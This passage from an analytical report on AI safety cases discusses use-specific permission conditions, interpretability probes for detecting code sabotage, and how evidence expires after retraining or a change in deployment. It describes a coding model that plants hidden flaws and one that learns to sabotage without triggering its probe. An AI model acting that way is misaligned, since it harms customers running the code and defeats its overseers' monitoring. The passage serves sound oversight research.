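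Konrad and colleagues go further and reject the idea that an explanation of a model's internal workings should decide whether it may be used, which they call the open-box fallacy. When people can check the outputs independently, they may not need to know how the model produced them. For example, a mathematician can rely on a model's proof once software has verified it, however the model found it. Understanding a model also doesn't make a particular use safe. In a field experiment they cite, consultants with AI did better on many tasks than those without it, but on one complex managerial task they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution. Permission should therefore be limited to a specific use and based on evidence from that use.

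They propose six conditions for any such use. It must have a defined scope, outputs that others can check, monitoring, someone who is accountable, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing permission. Each condition gets $v_i=1$ if it is met and documented and 0 if it isn't, and the overall result is the lowest value:

$$\mathrm{VC}_{\min}=\min_i v_i$$

A use that meets only five conditions scores 0, so excellent interpretability can't make up for a lack of monitoring. The rule would be demanding even in medicine, where the documents for only 62 of 692 AI devices approved by American regulators (9.0%) included a prospective study of the device's performance after release.

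This approach works well when errors show up quickly and do limited damage. It is much weaker for the coding model, because a planted flaw can go unnoticed for years, and withdrawing permission doesn't remove it from code that customers are already running. Konrad and colleagues' comparison with licensing surgeons is also limited, since one surgeon's hidden fault affects that surgeon's patients, while every copy of a model has the same fault. They concede that internal inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive goals. Their argument that it doesn't lead to control relies on the 53-point gap, which is weaker evidence than they suggest.

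For now, the strongest case is for giving internal evidence the power to stop a release but not to approve one by itself. As with written explanations, an alarm gives investigators something to check, while the value of a clean result depends on a detection rate, which nobody has measured on natural behaviour. The following evidence should make each side reconsider:

| Position | Evidence that should weaken it |
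|---|---|
| Safety cases need internal evidence | In blind trials, tests of behaviour find concealed faults as often as internal methods do, even in models that recognise tests |
| Internal evidence can't clear a system alone | Internal methods repeatedly find natural faults that investigators later confirm by other means, with few misses and a known false alarm rate |
| Checks on the specific use should decide | A system that meets all six conditions causes serious harm that an internal check had predicted or could have predicted |

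Evidence for the second row would be the hardest to collect, because a missed fault comes to light only if somebody finds it another way. Developers could start by recording the result of every internal check at release and comparing those results with later incidents.

### When evidence expires

Evidence about a model applies to a particular version in a particular use. Clymer and colleagues build this into their definition of a safety case, which covers a limited "deployment window". Extending the window requires a new assessment, and auditors should be able to revoke approval earlier if new evidence undermines the case.

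Retraining is the clearest reason evidence expires. The probe was trained on one version's activations, and even modest further training can change how the model represents sabotage. A negative result would then be misleading, because the probe might no longer detect sabotage. The developer therefore has to both rerun the probe on the updated model and confirm that it still finds sabotage planted in copies of that model.

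Training can make a check uninformative. If the developer penalises the model whenever a probe for code sabotage raises an alarm, the model may stop sabotaging code, or it may learn to do so without setting off the probe. The probe would raise no alarm in either case, so the developer would need a different check that was not used in training.

The same model can be deployed in different ways. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model but have different safeguards. A finding about the model's internal mechanisms should therefore apply to both, but a safety argument that relies on Fable's stronger safeguards doesn't apply to Mythos.

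Customers may not know that their evidence no longer applies to the model they are using. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out that many applications depend on a language model that another company maintains and can update without notice. A hospital could test one version and be using another the next day. It would need a contract that fixes the version or gives it time to repeat its tests before an update.

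| What happens | What the developer has to redo |
|---|---|
| Further training | The controls on newly planted saboteurs, then the 3,000 tasks |
| A new use or new tools for the model | The test tasks, and the simplification that they resemble real ones |
| Training that penalises alarms from the probe | The whole check, with a different method |
| Researchers find a flaw in the method | Every claim that depends on the method |
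| A serious incident | The starting probability and the estimate of what the tests miss |

Feakins and colleagues argue that developers who assemble a safety case only at release start too late. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and the final tests are only part of the evidence. For the coding model, this would mean planning the probe before training starts, keeping earlier versions for comparison, and making sure that training never rewards the model for evading the probe. Before release, the developer should also decide what would make it withdraw the model, such as one confirmed case of sabotage in a customer's code, and who has the authority to order the withdrawal.
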